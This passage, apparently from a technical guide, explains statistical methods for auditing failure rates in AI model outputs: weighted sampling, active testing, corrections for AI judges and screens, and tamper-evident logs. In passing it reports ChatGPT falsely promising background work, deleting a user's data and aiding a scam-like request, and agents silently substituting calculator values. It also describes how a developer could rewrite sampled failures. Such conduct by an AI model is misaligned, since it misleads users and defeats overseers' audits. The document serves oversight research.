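Replies in one conversation tend to resemble each other, as do prompts written from one template, so Kaur's divisor for the sample size, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, works here too. Here m is the number of replies per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between results within a conversation.

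Suppose the million outputs come from 100,000 conversations of ten replies each, and the auditor reviews 200 whole conversations, or 2,000 replies. If failures don't cluster by conversation, the standard error is still 0.07 points. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.3, the effective sample size is divided by 3.7, and the standard error rises to about 0.14 points. In the extreme case, where the 1,000 failures fill 100 conversations completely, the auditor has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. Most of the remaining samples contain one bad conversation, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5%, five times the true rate. An auditor who treated the 2,000 replies as independent would be far too confident in either result.

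The design makes more sense when the audit is limited by how many conversations reviewers can read. An auditor who can read 2,000 conversations could judge one reply in each, or all ten for a little more work. With a correlation of 0.3, judging all ten lowers the standard error from 0.07 to about 0.04 points. Even with a correlation of 1, judging all ten would not increase the standard error.

Conversations also differ in length. If the auditor draws conversations with equal probability and then picks one reply at random from each, a reply from a conversation with 50 replies needs 50 times the weight of a reply from a conversation with only one.

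### Unequal chances and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator

All these weights follow one rule, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Let π_i be the chance that output i enters the sample, and let y_i be 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is sound. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* is

**estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i**

with the sum taken over the reviewed outputs. An output with a 1-in-500 chance counts as 500 outputs when it enters the sample and as none when it doesn't, so on average it counts exactly once. The same is true at any chance above zero, so the estimate is unbiased.

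Each output can have its own chance of selection, π_i, which is useful when a screen gives scores instead of a simple flag. For each output, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the output if the number is below π_i. The auditor has to store π_i with the output, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

When failures are rare, an output's best chance of review is roughly proportional to the square root of its likelihood of being a failure. Making the chance proportional to the likelihood itself would oversample the outputs most likely to be failures. In the example, a flagged output is 99 times as likely as an unflagged one to be a failure, but Neyman allocation makes it only about 10 times as likely to be reviewed.

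Very small chances of review produce very large weights, which can let a single failure distort the estimate. If the screen rates some outputs as so unlikely to fail that they have a 1-in-100,000 chance of review, one failure among them counts as 100,000 failures and raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. One precaution is to choose some of the reviews by a simple random draw from the whole log. If 500 of the 2,000 reviews are chosen this way, every output has at least a 1-in-2,000 chance of review, so no single failure can add more than 0.2 percentage points.

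Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimate is too low, on average, by exactly what those outputs would have contributed. An auditor who reviewed only flagged outputs would estimate a rate of 0.05%, half the true rate, however carefully they weighted the results.

### Adapting the sample along the way

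An auditor who doesn't know where the failures are can use the first reviews to choose the rest. The simplest version has two stages. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) first reviews ten outputs from each stratum to estimate its spread, then applies Neyman allocation to the remaining reviews. If all ten outputs are correct, the observed spread is zero and the stratum might get almost no further reviews, so the paper adds 0.5 to both the correct and incorrect counts in each stratum before calculating the spread.

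Ten reviews are too few when failures are rare. In the example, a pilot of ten flagged and ten unflagged outputs has about a 60% chance of finding no failures. The two strata then appear to have the same spread, so the second stage divides the reviews between them by size alone. Only about 30 of the 2,000 reviews go to flagged outputs, and the standard error is about 0.064 points instead of 0.055. The screen's record in previous audits would be a better guide than such a small pilot. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead keeps revising the allocation as results come in, which accounts for uncertainty about the spreads.

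The best allocation also depends on how the auditor will use the result. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a developer that wants to approve or reject a new version as soon as it has enough evidence. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, but another design can reach a decision sooner because Neyman allocation may rarely label the prompts that most limit how fast evidence builds up.

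### Active testing and its corrections

*Active testing* applies the same idea to individual outputs. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, set out the procedure:

1. Train a *surrogate*, a second model that predicts how badly the system under test will do on each item.
2. Draw one item at random, giving items with a high predicted error a higher chance.
3. Have someone label the item, and record whether the system was right.
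4. Retrain the surrogate with the new label, if that is affordable, and draw again.
5. Weight the results to undo the uneven chances.

The last step needs more care than in an ordinary weighted sample because the chances change after every draw and the auditor can't draw the same output twice. Dividing each result by its chance of being drawn at that step estimates only the number of failures not yet found before the draw. Farquhar and colleagues' first correction adds the failures already found. Suppose the auditor has found 3 failures and the next output drawn had a 1-in-500 chance. The estimated total is 503 if that output is a failure and 3 if it is sound. Each draw gives an estimate that is correct on average, and the auditor averages them all.

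This correction gives earlier draws more weight than later ones for no good reason. Their second version, called LURE, removes the imbalance:

**estimated rate = (1/M) × Σ v_m × y_m**

**v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1]**

Here M is the total number of reviews, m is the position of the draw, q_m is the probability the auditor assigned to the output chosen at that draw, and y_m is 1 for a failure. At draw m there are N − m + 1 outputs left. If they are all equally likely to be drawn, the second bracket is zero and the weight is 1, as in a simple random sample. In a large log, an output with ten times that equal probability gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with a hundredth of that probability gets about 100. If the auditor reviews the whole log, every weight is 1.

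Both versions are unbiased if every remaining output has some chance at each draw. Auditors can meet that condition by sometimes drawing evenly from the whole log, whatever the surrogate predicts. (Farquhar and colleagues found that leaving the bias in can help when the labels are for training a neural network. An audit gets no such benefit.)

Kossen and colleagues tried active testing on image classifiers. To match the precision of random sampling, it needed about a quarter as many labels on the simpler image sets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories.

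The results depended heavily on the surrogate. When the researchers used one classifier's own uncertainty to choose images, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. The classifier was least likely to select the images it had confidently got wrong, and those mistakes mattered most. A simpler kind of model did best in that test because it made different mistakes. This is a reason not to use a language model's confidence to choose which of its answers people check, since the Apple model that Pandey and colleagues audited was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong.

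### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much computation for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. On four tasks that involved sorting text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, the squared error of the estimates was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, which means the typical error itself was only about 18% lower.

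Wrong labels made active testing do badly in one case, where a large surrogate guided the evaluation of an equally large model on film reviews. The researchers examined the 45 reviews on which the model seemed to have done worst and found that 75% were mislabeled. The problem disappeared after they removed the reviews with the highest apparent errors. The surrogate's predictions had probably matched the model's on those reviews, so they had little chance of selection and large weights if selected. A judge's mistakes can have the same effect in an ordinary stratified audit. Under the equal split in the worked example, one false alarm among the unflagged outputs adds 990 failures to the estimated total.

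An auditor who runs active testing once can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues propose estimating this variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted results. Their approximate 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs once there were at least 100 labels. They haven't proved that the method works in general, so it is better used as a warning sign than as a guarantee.

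In these tasks, the model chose among a few fixed answers. Liu and colleagues tried to extend the approach to models that write out an answer in full. Neither of their two versions with LURE weights beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate often gave a low chance of being sampled to questions on which the larger model was uncertain, so those questions had huge weights when they were sampled.

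The researchers got better results by returning to stratified sampling. A small model answers every question ten times, and they group the questions by how much its answers differ in meaning. They estimate each group's spread from how often its answers agree, add a constant so that no group gets too few reviews, and apply Neyman allocation. Every question in a group has the same chance of being selected, so one misleading prediction can't produce an enormous weight.

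This method reached the same precision as random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-5.4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. In a separate test, its squared error averaged 83.7% of that of random sampling. A perfect allocation over the same groups would have reached 82.8%, so better allocation could add almost nothing. Any further gain would have to come from groups that separate right answers from wrong ones more cleanly, as in the example, where most of the gain came from a better screen.

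None of these experiments involved failures as rare as one in 1,000. They used questions with checkable answers, so the gains may not carry over to a log of ordinary conversations, where the judge has to decide whether a reply was misleading. The gain can be much larger when the screen is good and failures are rare, as the last row of the table shows, but there may be no gain if the screen misses a whole kind of failure.

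### Estimating very rare failures

At a rate of one in a million, 2,000 reviews would almost certainly find nothing under any of these designs unless the screen were extremely good. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could include more of the conversations likely to cause misbehaviour and then correct for the bias, but somebody would still have to know which conversations those are.

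Developers have another option, which is to change the model so that the failure becomes common and then weight the results back. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity away from refusals. They collect its replies to a harmful request and have a judge mark the harmful ones. Each harmful reply then counts as

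**probability that the original model writes it / probability that the unsafe version writes it**

This is Horvitz and Thompson's idea, with the unsafe version determining how likely each reply is to be drawn. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is a thousandth as likely to write each of those 50. Together they count as 0.05 harmful replies in 500, which gives an estimated probability of one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 replies to produce one harmful reply on average. In experiments on five open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning.

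The first measurement shows why such estimates are useful. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave its single most likely reply to each of 313 plainly harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Asking repeatedly can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more requests after 1,000 replies each.

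The method requires access to the model's internals and to the probabilities of its replies, which outsiders usually lack for commercial systems. The unsafe version must also be able to write anything the original could, or some failures can never be selected. Even then, the result applies to only one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor can't treat one request as typical of what users will ask.

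### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues account for variation between prompts by basing their forecasts on p, the probability that a given prompt produces the behaviour in question.

The researchers found that, among the riskiest prompts, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies −ln p for the riskiest one by about the same fraction. Extending that line gives the forecast. In the made-up example below, the auditor has measured the first two rows and forecasts the rest by assuming that −ln p keeps shrinking by a third.

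| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The tests of misuse used questions that another AI model had written about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 questions, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some misses were much larger than tenfold. Underestimating risk is the worse error in a safety test. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions, not just the riskiest.

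In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, because calculating a sentence's probability takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest question would elicit the behaviour more than half the time.

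The method estimates how bad the worst prompts will be, which can matter more than the failure rate if one successful attack could cause great harm. It assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data and that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Attackers who learn from their failures break the second assumption. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the original set, and a popular assistant receives far more questions than that in a day.

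## When software decides which outputs people review

Companies usually have a classifier or an AI judge scan every output, and reviewers read the ones it flags. Reviewers find many more failures per hour this way than by reading outputs at random, but the software chooses the sample.

Someone has to decide how readily the screen flags outputs, which is hard when failures are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for made-up citations. If 2% of citations are fabricated, only about 16% of the best tool's flags are correct, so reviewers dismiss about five false alarms for every real fabrication. *HALLMARK* recommends a tool with few false alarms when reviewers are short of time, and one that catches more fabrications when missing one would be far worse than a wasted check. If a company raises the threshold for a flag, its reviewers will confirm fewer failures even though the system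 under audit hasn't changed.

### Verification bias

Suppose a service has produced 100,000 outputs, and 1,000 of them are failures. Screening software flags 600 of the failures and 1,400 acceptable outputs. People read all 2,000 flagged outputs and judge each one correctly.

The reviewers find that 30% of the flags are right, a share called the screen's *precision*. This helps a manager decide how many reviewers to hire. The failure rate across all outputs is much lower, at 1%. The reviewers also learn nothing about the 400 failures that the screen missed, and would have found the same 30% if it had missed 40 or 4,000. The *catch rate*, the share of all failures that the screen flags, would be 94% with 40 missed failures and 13% with 4,000.

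Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a biopsy after a worrying scan but not after a clean one, so most of the cancers the scan missed stay unknown. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this makes a test look better at catching disease and worse at clearing healthy people than it is. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for the bias in 1983.

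*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. The last column multiplies the number of patients in each group by the share of biopsies that found cancer. This multiplication is the core of Begg and Greenes's method.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
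|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The corrected catch rate is 67 of 117, or 57%.

### Checking what the screen passed

The same correction works for AI outputs if people also read a random sample of those the screen did not flag. In the example, a sample of 2,000 from the 98,000 unflagged outputs contains about 8 failures. Each sampled output represents 49 unflagged ones, so the screen missed an estimated 392 failures. The estimated catch rate is 600 out of 992, or about 60%, and the estimated failure rate of the whole log is just under 1%. Without the weighting, the catch rate would look like 99%, because 600 of the 608 failures found were flagged.

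The estimate is rough because it depends on only 8 failures. A count of 8 is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 3.5 to 15.8, so the number of missed failures could be between roughly 170 and 770, and the catch rate between 44% and 78%.

A smaller check is much less reliable. If people read only 200 unflagged outputs, there is a 44% chance that they find no failures, which would put the corrected catch rate at 100%. If they find one failure, the corrected rate is 55%. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 200 outputs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5% among the unflagged outputs, which would mean 1,470 missed failures and a catch rate of 29%.

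Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medicine. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies raises the corrected catch rate from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the rate to 70%.

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that only the screen's result affects whether someone reviews an output. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, show how easily a study can end up without suitable data. They analysed a trial in which 403 men each had three screening tests for prostate cancer. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, one had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had spotted something on his scan. The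 correction has to estimate the other 220 men's biopsy results from his, even though he wasn't chosen at random. Day and colleagues cite advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

Estimates of precision depend on a similar assumption. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that they stay unbiased if the test result alone decides which patients get checked, but not if doctors also use other information. Precision estimates for AI outputs can be biased in the same way if reviewers use other information to choose which flagged outputs to read.

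The two groups also need the same standard of review. If experts read the flagged outputs and a cheaper AI judge checks the rest, the judge may miss the same failures the screen missed, which would make the screen's catch rate look too high.

Some AI researchers now build this second check into their audits. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tests a pipeline that looks for false claims in medical answers. The main audit covered only questions the pipeline had flagged, so the pipeline's catch rate was measured only against the 59 errors that experts had confirmed among those questions. To estimate the errors outside that set, experts also read 100 claims the pipeline had accepted. Eleven were claims on which judges had disagreed, and 89 were drawn at random. The researchers weighted the two groups by size.

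Auditors can use a first round of checks to decide which outputs to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a study in which an AI model labelled LinkedIn records and people reread 650 of them. They found 73 misses, which the model should have flagged, and 14 false alarms. After weighting, the misses accounted for about 91% of the bias in the study's final estimate (90% interval 57% to 99%), so the next checks should go to unflagged records. When the researchers added a rule based on location, the misses' share fell to about half, and the best plan was to check both flagged and unflagged records.

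### Correcting a judge's count

Sometimes nobody rereads the flags, and the judge's count goes straight into a report. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening. If p is the true failure rate, then

**flagged share = catch rate × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p)**

where the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the judge flags. Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

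**p = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)**

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 100 failures and 999 sound outputs. The uncorrected failure rate is therefore about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate. The formula gives (1.099% − 1%) / (100% − 1%), which is 0.1%.

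That correction works only because the example supplies the exact false alarm rate. If the auditor believed the rate was 0.9%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.2%, and at 1.1% it would be slightly below zero. An auditor who estimates the false alarm rate from 2,000 sound outputs has a margin of error of about 0.44 percentage points, more than four times the failure rate itself. Having people read the 1,099 flagged outputs and find the 100 real failures among them would be far better. Because no real judge catches everything, people would still need to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

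The correction is more useful when failures are common. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true score, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

They also asked when this is better than using the human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on failures and sound outputs, their formula implies that it must be at least about 85% accurate to help when half the outputs are failures, about 99% when 1% are, and 99.9% when 0.1% are. None of the seven AI judges they tried was accurate enough at predicting users' votes on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

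### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require the auditor to estimate the judge's two error rates. The judge labels every output, and people label a random sample. The basic version is

**estimate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate, both on the sample)**

In the example with 1,000 failures, the screen flags 2% of the log. In a random sample of 2,000 outputs, people would find about 20 failures (1%), and the screen would have flagged about 40 outputs (2%). The estimated failure rate is 2% + (1% − 2%), or 1%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the screen is, because the sample measures the screen's average error.

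A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

**estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)**

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The auditor picks the λ that gives the smallest standard error. In this example, that λ is about 0.3. The table compares ways of using 2,000 human labels in the example. For the last row, the auditor samples flagged and unflagged outputs separately, using the stratified weights and Neyman allocation described earlier.

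| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.49 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.30 |
| Human labels alone | 0.22 |
| PPI++ | 0.20 |
| Stratified sample, weighted | 0.16 |

The basic version does worse than ignoring the screen because the screen is wrong about 1,800 outputs, while only 1,000 outputs are failures. PPI++ improves only slightly on human labels alone. The screen helps more when the auditor uses it to choose which outputs people label.

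### How the corrections perform with AI judges

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that the basic version is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than guessing. They then tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. Two AI judges predicted which answer the user had preferred, and the researchers used the real votes for a random tenth of the comparisons.

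Without correction, the 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and pair. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained it about as often as they should. But the usual formula would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

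Better judges do help. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a test on R-Judge, a benchmark where the AI judge's raw estimate was off by about 13 percentage points. After correction, the 90% intervals were valid and 16–20% narrower than with human labels alone. Without the judge, an auditor would need roughly 40–55% more human labels to get the same precision.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to get a steadier estimate. They use the human labels to work out a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping the error rates within those ranges. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods, and up to about 30% lower when they applied their method separately to outputs on which the judge was more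 and less confident. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

Corrections can also fail when comparing models, because a judge's error rates may differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark two models' answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and one of them did little better than guessing. The table shows that judge's results.

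| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion much worse. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model before sharing a correction between them, but this check doesn't guarantee a correct result. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly equal and the judge's error rates looked similar, the shared correction still put Gemma about 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

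Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it stays accurate when failures are more common in the labelled set than in real use, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, unless the auditor knows each output's chance of selection and weights for it.

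A company might use the labels it already has from people reading flagged outputs. In the example, those labels would give a human rate of 30% and a judge's rate of 100%, so the basic formula would return a failure rate of −68%. A negative rate is clearly a mistake, but a milder imbalance could give a wrong figure that looks plausible. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), which proposes software for monitoring agents after an audit, acknowledges that its monitor can't detect selection bias that nobody has declared.

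### When people can't judge reliably either

All of these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested this assumption on records of AI agents solving arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. One automatic detector looked for signs that the agent had rechecked a result. A researcher who reviewed its verdicts agreed with 67 of 81, or 83%. But most of the records contained no rechecking, so chance alone would have produced much of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

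The researcher had picked the records partly because detectors had flagged them, and could see the detectors' verdicts. Adeniji and colleagues therefore had two other people label 40 randomly chosen records without seeing any verdicts. Agreement with the detector, measured by kappa, was 0.28 for one person and −0.18 for the other, and their agreement with each other was 0.29. An auditor who corrected the detector to match either person would mostly be measuring that person's reading of an unclear question. Defining rechecking more clearly would help more than collecting more labels.

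Another detector looked for agents that silently replaced a wrong calculator result with a different value. Based on the two people's labels, 75–87% of its flags were right, but it caught only 50–71% of the cases. Someone who read only the flags would have thought it worked well, because they wouldn't have seen the cases it missed.

### Choosing conversations by the user's mood

A screen can also look for signs of failure in users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The judges then considered whether anything ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found.

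Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the request was ambiguous, and the user lost all their data. In another, it kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. Selecting conversations by worsening mood is good at finding problems that no test covers, because nobody has to list the failures in advance.

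The screen can also find failures by accident. ChatGPT helped one user write a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The screen picked the conversation because the message described the user as distressed, which the judge misclassified as the user's own mood.

A worsening mood is a weak signal even if it doubles the risk of a violation. If moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would hold about 10% of all violations. Even a perfect review of them would miss the other 90%. Like a review based on user complaints, it would miss many confident errors that left the user satisfied. The judges did find some problems that users hadn't noticed, but only in conversations where something else had upset the user.

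The selected conversations can't give a failure rate for ChatGPT either. Sheahan reports the ratio but not the two rates behind it. Comparisons between models are also risky, because a colder model could upset more users without making more mistakes. The judges found more problems with tone in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, but fewer untrue statements. This matched what users had said publicly, which is some evidence that the judges detect real differences.

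Sheahan tested the judges on a set in which problem cases were more common than in real use. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older models o3 and o1. This is a reasonable way to compare judges, but their precision will be higher on such a set than in real use. Suppose a judge catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations. Its precision is 95% when half the conversations contain a problem, and 15% when 1% do.

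### Reporting the strongest of many patterns

Once reviewers have a set of failures, they usually want to know where the failures concentrate. Software can test hundreds of possible patterns, such as long questions, certain topics or particular languages. Much of the apparent strength of the strongest pattern may be due to luck, as with the highest score among several equally good model variants. If an auditor tests 40 unrelated properties that have no effect on failures, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

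Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a check called JANUS. It has five steps:

1. Fix a list of yes/no properties before looking at the errors, and split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, calculate the difference in error rate between the discovery examples that have it and those that don't.
3. Shuffle the yes/no labels among the examples and repeat the calculation. These shuffled properties are *decoys*, and any difference they show comes from chance.
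4. Set the threshold at which the decoys suggest that no more than 10% of the surviving patterns are due to chance.
5. Report a surviving pattern only if the holdout examples show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

For step 4, suppose there are 10 real properties and 200 decoys. If 6 decoys (3%) pass a threshold, about 3% of the real properties, or 0.3 of the 10, should also pass by chance. If 6 real properties pass, an estimated 5% of them (0.3 out of 6) passed by chance.

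Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions they had designed, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in linked tables. The model failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the other questions. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved the long chains. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, although a program that searches for groups of questions with high error rates had found one in LongBench v2 with an error rate of 93%.

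In a separate analysis of LongBench, one property passed the decoy check with a difference of 36 points, but the difference was 5 points on the holdout examples. Repantis and colleagues say that selection may have exaggerated the first figure, but that the smaller result doesn't prove the true difference is zero.

The decoys themselves had no advantage over standard statistics. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common correction for testing many patterns at once, selected the same six patterns as the decoys, and none on the public benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, depending on the dataset, compared with about 1.5% for Benjamini–Hochberg. The holdout check, which is the part most worth copying, greatly reduced false reports from both methods.

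With samples this small, finding no patterns is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach about 36 points, or 46 in the LongBench set-up, before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of runs. An auditor with only about a hundred examples should treat most patterns as ideas to test on a fresh random sample.

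## Secure independent selection in a deployed system

Weights and corrections give a sound estimate of the failure rate only if the log is complete and accurate and the sample is drawn fairly. The developer usually controls both the log and the sampling. An outsider who wants to choose outputs without the developer's influence needs five things.

| What the outsider needs | What can happen without it |
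|---|---|
| A complete log | The developer leaves out the worst conversations |
| Proof that nobody has altered the log | The developer rewrites failures before reviewers read them |
| A draw the developer can't predict | The developer works out the selection early and cleans up only those outputs |
| Judges who don't know the reason for each selection | Reviewers are harsher on outputs they know a screen has flagged |
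| Freedom to publish | The developer releases the flattering audits and buries the others |

Some of this can happen without dishonesty. For example, a logging system may drop every conversation in which the assistant crashed, and those conversations probably contain failures more often than the rest.

### Committing to the log before the draw

A developer can prove later that it hasn't altered a log, without showing the log to anyone now, by publishing a fingerprint of it. A *hash function* is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find a second file with the same one. A workable procedure has seven steps:

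1. Before the audit period starts, the developer and the auditor publish the definition of the population, the standard for a failure and the number of outputs to review.
2. During the period, the service gives every output a serial number and stores it. At the end, the developer computes a fingerprint for each entry, and then one fingerprint for the whole list of fingerprints.
3. The developer publishes that last fingerprint and the number of entries. This is the *commitment*.
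4. On a later date fixed in advance, people meet in public and roll dice to produce a long random number, the *seed*.
5. A published program turns the seed into a list of serial numbers. Anyone who runs the program with the same seed gets the same list.
6. The developer opens those entries to reviewers in a secure room. The auditor checks the list of fingerprints against the published one, and each opened entry against its own fingerprint.
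7. The reviewers judge the entries, and the auditor publishes the result, including how many entries the developer failed to produce.

(Someone holding the list of fingerprints could guess that a short reply was "Yes" and confirm the guess. To prevent this, the developer adds a random string to each entry before computing its fingerprint.)

The developer has to commit to the log before it can learn the seed. In the earlier example, the log has 1,000,000 outputs, including 1,000 failures, and 2,000 outputs are reviewed. A developer that knew the seed before committing could get a perfect score by rewriting only the failures due for review, which would number about two. Without the seed, it would have to find and rewrite 500 failures just to halve the expected failure rate. If it rewrote them after publishing the fingerprint, the draw would have a 63% chance of including at least one rewritten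 entry, which would fail the check.

The draw can still favour suspicious outputs. If the developer commits to each output's flag along with its text, the program can select a larger share of the flagged ones, and everyone knows the selection probabilities needed to weight the results. To keep the judges blind, the auditor then removes the flags, shuffles the entries and mixes in some outputs whose correct verdict is already known. These extra outputs test the judges and don't count towards the failure rate.

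### How election audits do it

The *risk-limiting audit* used in American elections is a working example of this procedure. People read randomly drawn paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whether because of a bug or fraud.

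Colorado audits every statewide election this way. The table compares the steps in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) with what would correspond to them in an AI audit.

| Colorado's election audit | Equivalent in an AI audit |
|---|---|
| By the tenth day after the election, each county uploads a list of its ballots and the machine's reading of each one, with fingerprints of both files | The developer commits to its log and to its own screen's verdict on each output |
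| On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die to make a seed of at least 20 digits | A public draw produces the seed |
| The state, not the county, picks the ballots and publishes the list | A published program picks the entries |
| Boards of voters nominated by the major parties read the ballots | Reviewers with no stake in the result judge the outputs |
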